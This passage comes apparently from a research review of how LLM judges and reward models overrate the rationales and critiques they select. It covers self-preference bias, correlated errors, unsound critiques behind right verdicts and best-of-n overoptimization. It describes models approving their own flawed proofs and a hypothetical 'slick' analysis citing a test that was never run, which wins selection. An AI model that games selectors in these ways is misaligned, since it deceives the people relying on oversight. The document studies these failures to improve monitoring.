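| $f_i$ | Liking for features | Longer analyses get higher scores | Yes | Yes |
| $u_i$ | Scoring noise | The same text gets 0.8 on one run and 0.7 on the next | Yes | No |

The patch mishandles negative numbers. A request for −3 lines returns everything from the fourth line onward, and none of the eight analyses mentions this bug.

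Selection inflates the three parts that differ between rationales. A rationale is more likely to win if it is more persuasive than it deserves to be, has features the selector tends to score highly, or gets a high score by chance. The shared error can't affect which rationale wins, but it affects how far the winning score is from the truth.

Scoring noise is the easiest part to measure, because one can repeat the judgment. Yagubyan ran each question 50 times and found that a majority vote gained little beyond about 20 runs. Repetition can't reveal a persuasive error in a rationale, since the selector may score that rationale too highly every time.

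Unlike a persuasive error, a preference for certain features favors the same kind of text across cases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on such preferences. In one, long medical answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. In another, language-model judges rated text higher than human evaluators did when its wording was predictable to the model.

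Their own experiment tested whether models favor what they have written. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. Every model was biased towards its own answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Differences in quality can't explain the gap, because the model and the other judges ranked identical texts.

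Such results don't show that a model recognizes its own work. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge model voted for its own answer although it was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with a similarly bad one by another model to see whether the judge would choose it as often. Only about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant after this correction. One small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 41.4% chance of winning, but gave similarly bad answers by other models a chance 2.3 points higher. A Gemma model still favored its own bad answers by 22.9 points.

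For an oversight pipeline, the fact that a selector overrates a rationale matters more than why. A selector that can't distinguish a bad rationale from a good one will overrate the bad one whether or not it is biased toward its own style. The effect of such a bias depends on who wrote the rationales. If the selector wrote all eight, a general bias toward its own text adds about the same amount to every score. This shared error doesn't change which rationale wins, but it could lift the winner over a fixed threshold. If the rationales come from several models, the same bias can decide the winner. Even among one model's eight rationales, a bias toward predictable wording can favor the most conventional one.

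### Why similar rationales suffer less from the curse

Suppose the true values are equal, and each score's error has standard deviation $e$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two rationales, so that 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Each error then consists of a common part with variance $re^2$ and an individual part with variance $(1-r)e^2$. Adding the common part to every score doesn't change their order, so selection works only on the individual part:

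$$\text{overstatement} = k_n\, e\sqrt{1-r}.$$

The next table applies this to eight rationales, with errors in units of $e$. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of the error.

| Correlation $r$ | Overstatement by the best of eight | Typical error of a single rationale | Typical error of the average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
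| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Lowering the temperature would make the rationales more alike. As they become more alike, the overstatement from selection disappears, but a single rationale is exactly as unreliable as before. Eight nearly identical rationales are no more useful than one, because the pipeline loses the chance to cancel errors by averaging. The last column shows this loss.

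The eight scores move closer together, but this isn't evidence of accuracy. Eight scores near 0.8 could mean that the truth is 0.8 and there is no shared error, or that the truth is 0.5 and all eight are 0.3 too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for panels of judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Any amount can be moved from the true quality to the shared error without changing a single score, so no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, and finding the shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

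An error shared by all the rationales for one answer is harmless only while those rationales compete with each other. When the pipeline compares answers, the error can make that answer win. Afrin and Shihab distinguish a constant error, which affects all answers to a prompt equally and so cancels in the comparison, from one that depends on the answer. The second kind remains after averaging over judges, and a search for high-scoring answers can exploit it. For example, if no rationale considers negative numbers, patches that mishandle them will keep getting good scores.

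Correlation can therefore reduce the curse or preserve it, depending on what the errors have in common. An error common to all the options cancels when the pipeline chooses among them, but an error common to all the *scorings* of one option gives that option an advantage every time. Arbuzov gives an example in which language-model judges rank 20 equally good models. A single judge overstates the winner by 2.09 units. The average of ten judges overstates it by only 0.66 if their tastes are unrelated, but by 1.07 if their tastes have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, no number of judges would bring the overstatement below 0.89. The same applies to several selectors that all overrate the same false rationale.

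### How correlated are repeated judgments?

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven openly available models. Each model judged ten times whether a response agreed with a reference answer, at a temperature of 0.7 to allow variation. In some runs the researchers withheld the reference. On the main set of questions, after separating correct from incorrect responses, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and showed no clear relation to model size.

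Such correlations leave little independent evidence. For $n$ judgments with correlation $r$, the equivalent number of independent ones is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. No number of judgments can be worth more than $1/r$ independent ones, and $1/r$ was at most 2 on this set of questions. Treating the judgments as independent made the estimates far too confident. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that makes this assumption and calculated 42 ranges that should have contained the true rate of false acceptances 95% of the time, but none of them did.

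If errors in numerical scores were correlated to the same degree, the overstatement would be between 26% and 71% of its value for independent errors. This is a rough guide at best, because the judgments were yes-or-no verdicts and Zhang and Martinez switched off extended reasoning where they could. Long rationales have more opportunities to diverge, so their errors may be less correlated.

The texts do differ, at least in their steps. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) split sampled reasoning into steps and matched those with the same meaning. Samples from one model shared 36.9% of their steps, versus 28.5% for samples from several models. On one tax question, 12 samples from four models split evenly between two answers. The wrong answer depended on a miscalculated percentage that appeared in only two samples, so comparing the samples could expose it. If the mistake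 had appeared in all 12, it would have looked like agreement.

Using different models helps, but much less than adding the same number of independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. That is better than the one or two independent judgments that Zhang and Martinez got from ten runs of a single model, though the tasks were different.

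The 94% for the log-file patch therefore looks far too high. Zhang and Martinez measured a correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. At that correlation, eight analyses provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, so five favorable analyses out of eight would support a probability much closer to 50% than to 94%.

### Choosing the harshest rationale

As a precaution, a pipeline might keep the lowest-scoring rationale instead of the highest-scoring one. If the scores are unbiased estimates of the answer's quality, this underestimates the quality instead of overestimating it. With independent normal errors, the lowest of eight scores is too low by 1.42 standard deviations on average.

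In the example with eight rationales that are each right 80% of the time, a rule that rejects an answer after a single unfavorable rationale would reject 83% of good answers and accept only about three in a million bad ones. A rule that accepts an answer after a single favorable rationale makes the opposite mistake and accepts 83% of bad answers. Correlated errors make both rules less extreme. If all eight verdicts always agreed, each rule would be wrong 20% of the time for both good and bad answers.

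The reversal applies only to the answer's score, and confidence in the criticism is still too high. A single rationale that calls the answer bad with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, but the harshest of eight is right only about 55% of the time. The pipeline scores the answer too low because it overestimates how likely the criticism is to be correct, which is why DeepSeekMath-V2 confirms alleged faults before it accepts a low score. An engineer who receives only the harshest analysis should at least know how many others the model wrote and how many of them found the same fault.

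## What has been found in systems that select among written analyses?

Several research groups have built systems that write many analyses of one answer, score them and rely on the one that scores highest. Their papers mostly report whether this improves the verdicts, and they contain much less evidence on whether the chosen analysis is as good as its score suggests.

### Keep one critique or pool several?

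Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model based on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each question, it first writes "principles", the criteria for judging the answers to that question. It then writes a critique that applies them and gives every answer a score from 1 to 10. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so a second run could produce different principles and therefore a different critique.

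The simplest way to combine the runs is to add the scores, which Liu and colleagues call voting. If one critique scores two answers 7 and 6 and another scores them 5 and 8, the totals are 12 and 14, and the second answer wins. The researchers shuffled the answers before each run so that a preference for whichever came first wouldn't always favor the same answer.

To select among critiques, they added their "meta" reward model, which estimates how likely each critique's scores are to favor the right answer. The pipeline ranks 32 critiques by this estimate, keeps the top few and adds up only their scores. The table shows the average accuracy on four benchmarks.

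| Critiques written | Critiques that count | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67.9% |
| 1, at temperature zero | 1 | 69.9% |
| 8 | all 8 | 70.6% |
| 32 | all 32 | 71.0% |
| 32 | the top one | 71.5% |
| 32 | the top 8 | 72.7% |
| 32 | the top 16 | 72.8% |

Selecting the top critique was 3.6 points more accurate than picking one at random, but only half a point more accurate than pooling all 32. Pooling the best 8 or 16 worked better than using the top critique alone or pooling all 32.

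The normal model may explain this. If the selector's scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 32 is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, while the top eight average 1.24 and the top sixteen 0.78. Pooling sixteen therefore loses more than half of the measured lead over the mean, but part of that lead was luck, and the separate errors of the sixteen critiques partly cancel.

The gains are smaller when compared with a single critique written at temperature zero, which scored 69.9%, 2 points more than a single critique sampled at 0.5. The randomness that makes the critiques differ therefore also lowers their score, and pooling all 32 scored only 1.1 points higher than the single critique at temperature zero.

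The results behind the average also differ widely between benchmarks. Reward Bench mixes chat, reasoning and safety. PPE Preference contains choices made by the public, and PPE Correctness has tasks with checkable answers. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column of the next table shows results for a classic reward model that the team trained from the same base.

| Benchmark | All 32 critiques | Top critique only | Classic reward model |
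|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 60.4% | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Reward Bench | 88.5% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| RMB | 69.7% | 65.2% | 57.9% |

Keeping only the top critique was the best setting on PPE Correctness but the worst way to use the 32 critiques on RMB, where it was hardly better than one random critique, at 64.4%.

The top critique beat voting on the two benchmarks where the classic reward model also beat voting, and it did worst where the classic model was furthest behind. One possible explanation is that the meta reward model, which is also a single-number model built on Gemma 2, partly judges the answers itself and gives high scores to critiques that agree with it. Its score would then be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. Four benchmarks are too few to establish this. Another plausible explanation is that tasks with a checkable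 answer more often depend on one decisive fault, which a single good critique can find.

Most of DeepSeek-GRM's errors on PPE Correctness seem to be shared across its sampled critiques. If every critique misses the same mistake, a pipeline can't select one that catches it. Accuracy rose only from 59.5% with one sampled critique to 60.4% with 32, but it reached 91.6% when the researchers gave the model the correct answer for reference.

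Liu and colleagues also tested a model that writes a critique and then outputs a number through an extra layer. Pooling eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points. The numbers hardly changed from run to run, even though the critiques changed a lot.

These accuracies don't show whether the meta reward model's scores were inflated. Training pushes the model's output towards the probability that a critique picks the right answer, so the average score of the top critiques could be compared with their accuracy. If they had an average score of 0.85 and were right 71.5% of the time, the scores would overstate their accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. If their average score was 0.715 with the same accuracy, there would be no overstatement.

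### Confirming the harshest analysis

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to analyze mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fatally flawed. To discourage invented faults, they added meta-verification, in which a model checks whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score.

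Mathematicians graded a set of analyses by this standard, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict the grades. They then multiplied the verifier's training reward by the meta-verifier's grade. Among analyses with the right score, those that described imaginary faults now received a lower reward than those that described real ones.

The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. However, the grades came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the training reward. Training makes highly graded analyses more common whether or not they deserve the grade, so part of the increase may come from analyses that the meta-verifier mistakenly grades too highly. The unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the analyses improved, because replacing an imaginary fault with a real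 one often doesn't change the proof's score. To find out, mathematicians would have to grade the new analyses too.

The same check lets the system label new proofs without people:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the model checks it $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
3. The pipeline looks at the analyses that give the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no alleged fault holds up in any analysis, it gets 1. The pipeline discards all other proofs or sends them to experts.

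Checking complaints this way remedies the problem with the harshest rationale. In the earlier example, half of the answers were good, each of eight analyses was right 80% of the time, and the harshest was right only about 55% of the time. Suppose the checks confirm 90% of real faults and 5% of invented ones. Any one analysis of a good proof then produces a confirmed complaint with probability $0.2 \times 0.05$, or 1%. The chance that at least one of the eight produces a confirmed complaint is about 8%, compared with an 83% chance of a complaint before the checks. Nearly every bad proof still gets a confirmed complaint, so such a complaint is right about 93% of the time. Requiring confirmed complaints from two analyses raises that to over 99%.

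These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a convincing false complaint might appear in several analyses and pass every check. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and they used no human labels in their last two rounds of training.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested a stricter rule without such checks. Their verifier analyzes a proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof valid every time. On 94 expert-labeled proofs, this rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

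If the eight analyses had been independent and each had accepted a valid proof 81.4% of the time, all eight would have accepted it only 19% of the time. All eight would also almost never have accepted an invalid proof, whereas the real system accepted 15% of invalid proofs. So the analyses mostly agreed with each other, even when they were wrong, which is why the rule did little harm to valid proofs but let many invalid ones through.

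### A model that scores its own work

Shao and colleagues also had a model write a proof and assess it in the same run. At first, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This is a serious problem for using a model as its own selector, because a model that approves every proof can't rank them.

They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. About three quarters of the reward depended on the proof, and the rest on whether the self-assessment gave the right score and identified real faults. In a later test on 31 olympiad problems, the trained model made 32 attempts at each, revising its proofs as it went. The attempt it scored highest was much better than the average attempt.

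This is selection among proofs, but it shows that training can make a model's scores for its own work useful. It is less clear how useful they are, because the team's own verifier graded the proofs. The proof-writing model had started each round of training as a copy of a verifier, so the two probably missed some of the same flaws. A proof with such a flaw would get high scores from both the selector and the grader.

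Mathematicians provided a more independent check by marking the system's best proofs for 24 competition problems. For this test, the system used much more computation and ranked each proof by its average score over 64 analyses. The mathematicians accepted complete solutions to 20 of the problems, all of which had passed all 64 analyses. For the rest, the model had usually identified the real faults itself. The top scores seem to have been reliable, but they were averages that rated proofs rather than individual analyses, and 24 problems are a small sample.

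### Longer critiques find more bugs and invent more

People graded the chosen critiques in two older OpenAI projects. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write summaries, criticize them and estimate the probability that a critique is valid and helpful. They used this estimate to choose among critiques. The summaries improved more when the model revised them using the chosen critiques than when it revised them without any critique.

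Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used it to train a critic called CriticGPT and to search for good critiques.

The search builds a critique step by step. The software forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and samples four versions. It keeps the two with the highest reward scores, makes the critic add another quoted passage to each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

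$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

The second term is a bonus for length. The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five quoted passages. The formula for the best of $n$ independent draws doesn't apply directly to this search, because later critiques start from text that was already selected in an earlier round.

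McAleese and colleagues needed the bonus because no critique was best in every respect. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the inserted bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or imaginary one. Rationale 6 for the log-file patch, for example, mixed the real bug with a false complaint. A larger $\lambda$ made the chosen critiques more complete but less accurate, and they didn't know which balance would help human raters most.

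Someone has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed bug before "true reliability" can be a single number. Until then, nobody can say whether a winning score is too high.

The results of search also depended on which model wrote the critiques. When the researchers applied the same search and reward model to ordinary ChatGPT, the critiques became more complete but never reached the accuracy of CriticGPT's best ones.

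In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a human had rated flawless. Critiques with higher reward scores were more likely to identify a problem that people judged real, and less likely to include one they judged invented. This is evidence that higher-scoring critiques are better, but it doesn't rule out that the scores overstate their quality.

Human selectors can give inflated scores too. The contractors rated three model critiques alongside a "gold" critique based on their own description of the bug. They typically rated their own critique higher than an independent rater did, although they sometimes preferred a model critique. For the final evaluation, the researchers hid where each critique came from and made sure nobody rated their own. An oversight pipeline would need similar precautions if it asks engineers to choose among analyses that include their own.

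### Right verdicts with unsound rationales

Most automatic selectors learn from verdicts because those labels are easy to collect. It therefore matters how often a right verdict comes with unsound reasons. Wang and colleagues (2026), *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *ENGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each counted such cases using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two answers and explain their choice. The next table shows the share of right verdicts whose critiques failed the researchers' test of soundness.

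| Source | Model | Unsound critiques among right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% |
| Lai and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% |
| Lai and colleagues | GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 11.7% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 40.0% |
| Lai and colleagues | RRM-32B | 59.0% |
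| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, with training on critiques | 17.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, without a reward for sound critiques | 25.8% |

The figures depend heavily on the test. Two studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one estimate is double the other. Wang and colleagues, who reported the 20–30% range above, compared each critique with the reasons people had written. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro combine the human reviews into one reference and then judge whether the critique contained the reference's main points. Gemini 3 Pro also got the best result in their tests, with 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and less than 2% on two other benchmarks. Because it wrote the references and did the grading, these figures probably make it look better than it is.

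All these tests can also be too strict, because a critique fails if it gives a good reason that the human reviewers didn't mention. But even by the lower figures for leading models, about one right verdict in eight came with the wrong reasons.

On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B picked the right answer 74.1% of the time, but it did so with a sound critique only 44.5% of the time. If a selector trained on verdicts gave these critiques scores that were perfectly calibrated to whether the verdict was right, the scores would average 0.741. Anyone who read them as the probability that a critique is both right and sound would overestimate that probability by almost 30 percentage points on average. This error is present before any selection among critiques, so any error from the optimizer's curse would add to it.

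Models are more likely to have a bad reason for a correct verdict when they reject something than when they accept it. Kong and colleagues measured this with 888 proofs that experts had analyzed in detail. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but rejected only 55.1% for acceptable reasons. It accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs, whether or not acceptable reasons were required. Across eleven models, requiring acceptable reasons lowered the share of correctly rejected proofs by 12.3 points on average. Rejecting a proof properly requires finding the right fault, which accepting one does not.

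A selector might screen out unsound rationales, but this is difficult without a human-written reference. Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand and asked three models whether each was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When the models could compare the critiques with human ones, the best methods raised these figures to 94%, 86% and 78%. The sample is tiny, and newer models are likely to do better. The large improvement still matters because a pipeline that needs a reward model usually has no human critique for comparison.

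Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make unsound critiques more common among those verdicts. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound critiques also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. With a reward that also required sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the unsound share fell to 29.2%. A smaller model trained on verdicts alone showed almost no increase in the unsound share.

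As with DeepSeekMath-V2, the improvement is hard to trust. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for both the training data and the test. The lower figure from Li and colleagues is more convincing because they used a Qwen model to prepare the training material and GPT-5.5 to compare the results with human critiques.

Unsound reasons may also matter when a verdict is used as a training reward. Lai and colleagues trained the same small language model twice, once with RRM-32B as the reward model and once with Qwen3-14B. The two reward models were about equally accurate on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B produced many more unsound critiques. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The reward models can differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove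 that the unsound critiques were responsible.

### Has anyone measured the overstatement directly?

No published study appears to compare the winning scores of rationales with independent labels as the number of rationales grows. The overstatement $E[s_{i^*} - q_{i^*}]$ for rationales is therefore a theoretical prediction, supported by measurements of similar choices.

Each system above lacks something such a study needs. Liu and colleagues varied the number of critiques they sampled and knew the right verdicts, but they reported the selected critiques' accuracy and not their average score. The grades of 0.85 and 0.96 in DeepSeekMath-V2 are averages over all analyses, and no independent grader checked them. McAleese and colleagues had human ratings of the winning critiques, but they selected those critiques by a reward score plus a bonus for length, which isn't on the same scale as the 1-to-7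 ratings.

The closest measurements are of language model outputs other than rationales. In the tests described earlier, the rewritten instructions that Hu and Tang selected and the highest-scoring of 32 responses both did worse on average than their scores suggested. The gap could be smaller for rationales if their errors are more strongly correlated, or larger if a persuasive style misleads the selector.

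The experiment wouldn't be difficult, because some of the tasks that Saunders and colleagues designed in 2022 already provide most of what it needs. In one, a model adds two six-digit numbers and a critique names a digit that is wrong. A short program can check every critique, and the model already scores each one with a probability that it is valid. One could sample 64 critiques of each sum, pick the highest-scoring of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, and compare the average score of the picks with the fraction that are valid. Sums are much easier to check than code reviews, so if the scores overstated validity only slightly on sums, that wouldn't rule out a large overstatement in practice.

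## Does sampling more rationales make the chosen one worse?

The winning score can be too high even while the choice keeps improving, as with the examiner's prize essay. If rationales were like those essays, a pipeline could sample as many as compute allowed, and only the score would need correcting. The choice itself gets worse only if the selector makes its serious mistakes among the rationales it scores highest.

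### A selector that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a reward model writes three kinds of analysis. Out of every 100, 79 are weak, 20 are good, and one is slick and cites output from a test that was never run. The selector scores the weak ones 0.3 and the good ones 0.8, which equal their true reliabilities. It scores the slick one 0.9, although its true reliability is 0.1. Averaged over all analyses, the selector's scores are only 0.008 too high.

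| Rationales sampled | Winner is weak | Winner is good | Winner is slick | Winning score | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 39% | 57% | 4% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 15% | 77% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2% | 83% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 512 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At first, sampling more rationales helps because the set is more likely to contain a good one. The chosen rationale's reliability peaks at 0.69 with about 12 samples. By then most sets already contain a good rationale, and further sampling mainly raises the chance of including a slick one, which always gets the highest score. With about 85 or more samples, picking a rationale at random would be better than picking the top scorer. The highest score keeps rising throughout, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell that reliability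 is falling.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze this pattern in general. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reliability of rationales at rank $u$, where a rank of 0.99 means that the score beats 99% of the others. The winner's reliability is then

$$E[q_{i^*}] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank, and it concentrates near the top as $n$ grows. With 8 rationales, 57% of winners come from the top tenth of scores and 8% from the top hundredth. With 64, nearly half come from the top hundredth.

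Gui and colleagues prove that the chosen rationale can get worse as $n$ increases only if $Q$ falls somewhere. A fall in $Q$ doesn't guarantee this, because sampling can smooth it out. In the normal model $Q$ always rises, but in the example it rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and then drops to 0.1.

Ordinary tests of a selector can miss such a drop because they average over all ranks, and the top hundredth hardly affects the average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case from a different field. A statistical model that predicts outcomes from the level of a treatment fits the historical data almost perfectly. It recommends the highest level, which is one of the few levels where its prediction is wrong, and the actual benefit there is zero.

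### How fast do large errors become rare?

Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error. A very high score can then come from high quality or a large error, and the more common of the two is usually the cause. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 5 is about 290 times as common as an error above 6, so a score of 6 very likely reflects some real quality. If instead the chance of an error exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size, an error above 5 is only 1.7 times as common as one above 6, and a score of 6 is weak evidence of quality.

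Errors of the second type are called heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the effect of keeping only outputs that score above a threshold and then raising that threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the remaining outputs returns to that of a random output. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

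Reliability has an upper limit, a case Gui and colleagues cover. As $n$ grows, the winner's reliability approaches the maximum if errors are normal, but returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. In their simulations with clearly heavy tails, true quality rose and then fell within 512 samples. With only slightly heavy tails, it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies an eventual fall. So a curve that is still rising at 64 rationales may not still be rising at 500.

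Heavy-tailed errors alone bring selection down to the level of a random pick, but no lower. The chosen rationale can be worse than a random pick only if the errors depend on quality. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can then cause this, provided the worst outputs have the widest errors. In one simulation, true quality ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7 with a mean of zero, and selecting from 512 samples gave a result 1.9 below the peak. Another failing selector still ordered most candidates correctly, with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

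Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have bell-curve scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If the correct answers have the higher mean but the wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls towards zero. The wrong side catches up at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

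$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If the mean scores differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it gives about 3,000. A modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore determine whether the problem appears after a few samples or never in practice. The formula only roughly estimates when the highest scores of correct and wrong answers become equal, and it doesn't give the exact best $n$.

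### What bounded scores change

A selector's scores usually have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, which matters a great deal in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues show that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous average reward by very rarely producing an extremely overrated output. Because these outputs are so rare, the model hardly drifts from its starting point, and the usual penalty for drift doesn't prevent the problem. Bounded rewards do prevent it, because no single output can score high enough to make up for being rare.

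Best-of-n is less exposed to that trick because it can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was before selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions.

But bounding the scores doesn't stop best-of-n from choosing badly, because the choice depends only on their order. Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the same rationale on top, and the slick analyses in the example win with a score of 0.9 on such a scale. The bound does limit overestimates, since no score can exceed 1, but it limits them least for poor rationales. A rationale with a reliability of 0.9 can be overrated by at most 0.1, while one with a reliability of 0.1 can be overrated by as much as 0.9. The errors therefore can't be fully independent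 of quality, although the more reassuring theorems assume they are.

A coarse scoring scale limits the harm from sampling more rationales. Suppose the selector gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and the pipeline breaks ties at random. Once one rationale scores 10, sampling more makes no difference on average, because the winner is as reliable as the average rationale with that score.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two small reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model scores that were close to a bell curve. Such light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are probably not independent of quality.

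### The rise and fall in best-of-n experiments

Gao and colleagues gave the standard description of the decline in 2022. They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the chosen outputs have become. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

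$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in true reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000. The last column below shows what it implies for a reward model whose peak happens to be at 64 samples.

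| $n$ | KL | $d$ | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 85% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 100% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 40% |

If this curve applies, stopping too early does little harm, since 16 samples already give 94% of the best result, and neither does going somewhat too far. The decline is much faster if the peak comes early. With a peak at 4 samples, the whole gain is gone by about 34.

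Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$, the part that causes the decline, mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in training, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer ones. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true rewards, and they trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data, a quantity that rises by only 40% when the data grows 500-fold. In their theoretical model, the KL divergence that the data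 can support grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, the safe number of samples should grow about in proportion to the data.

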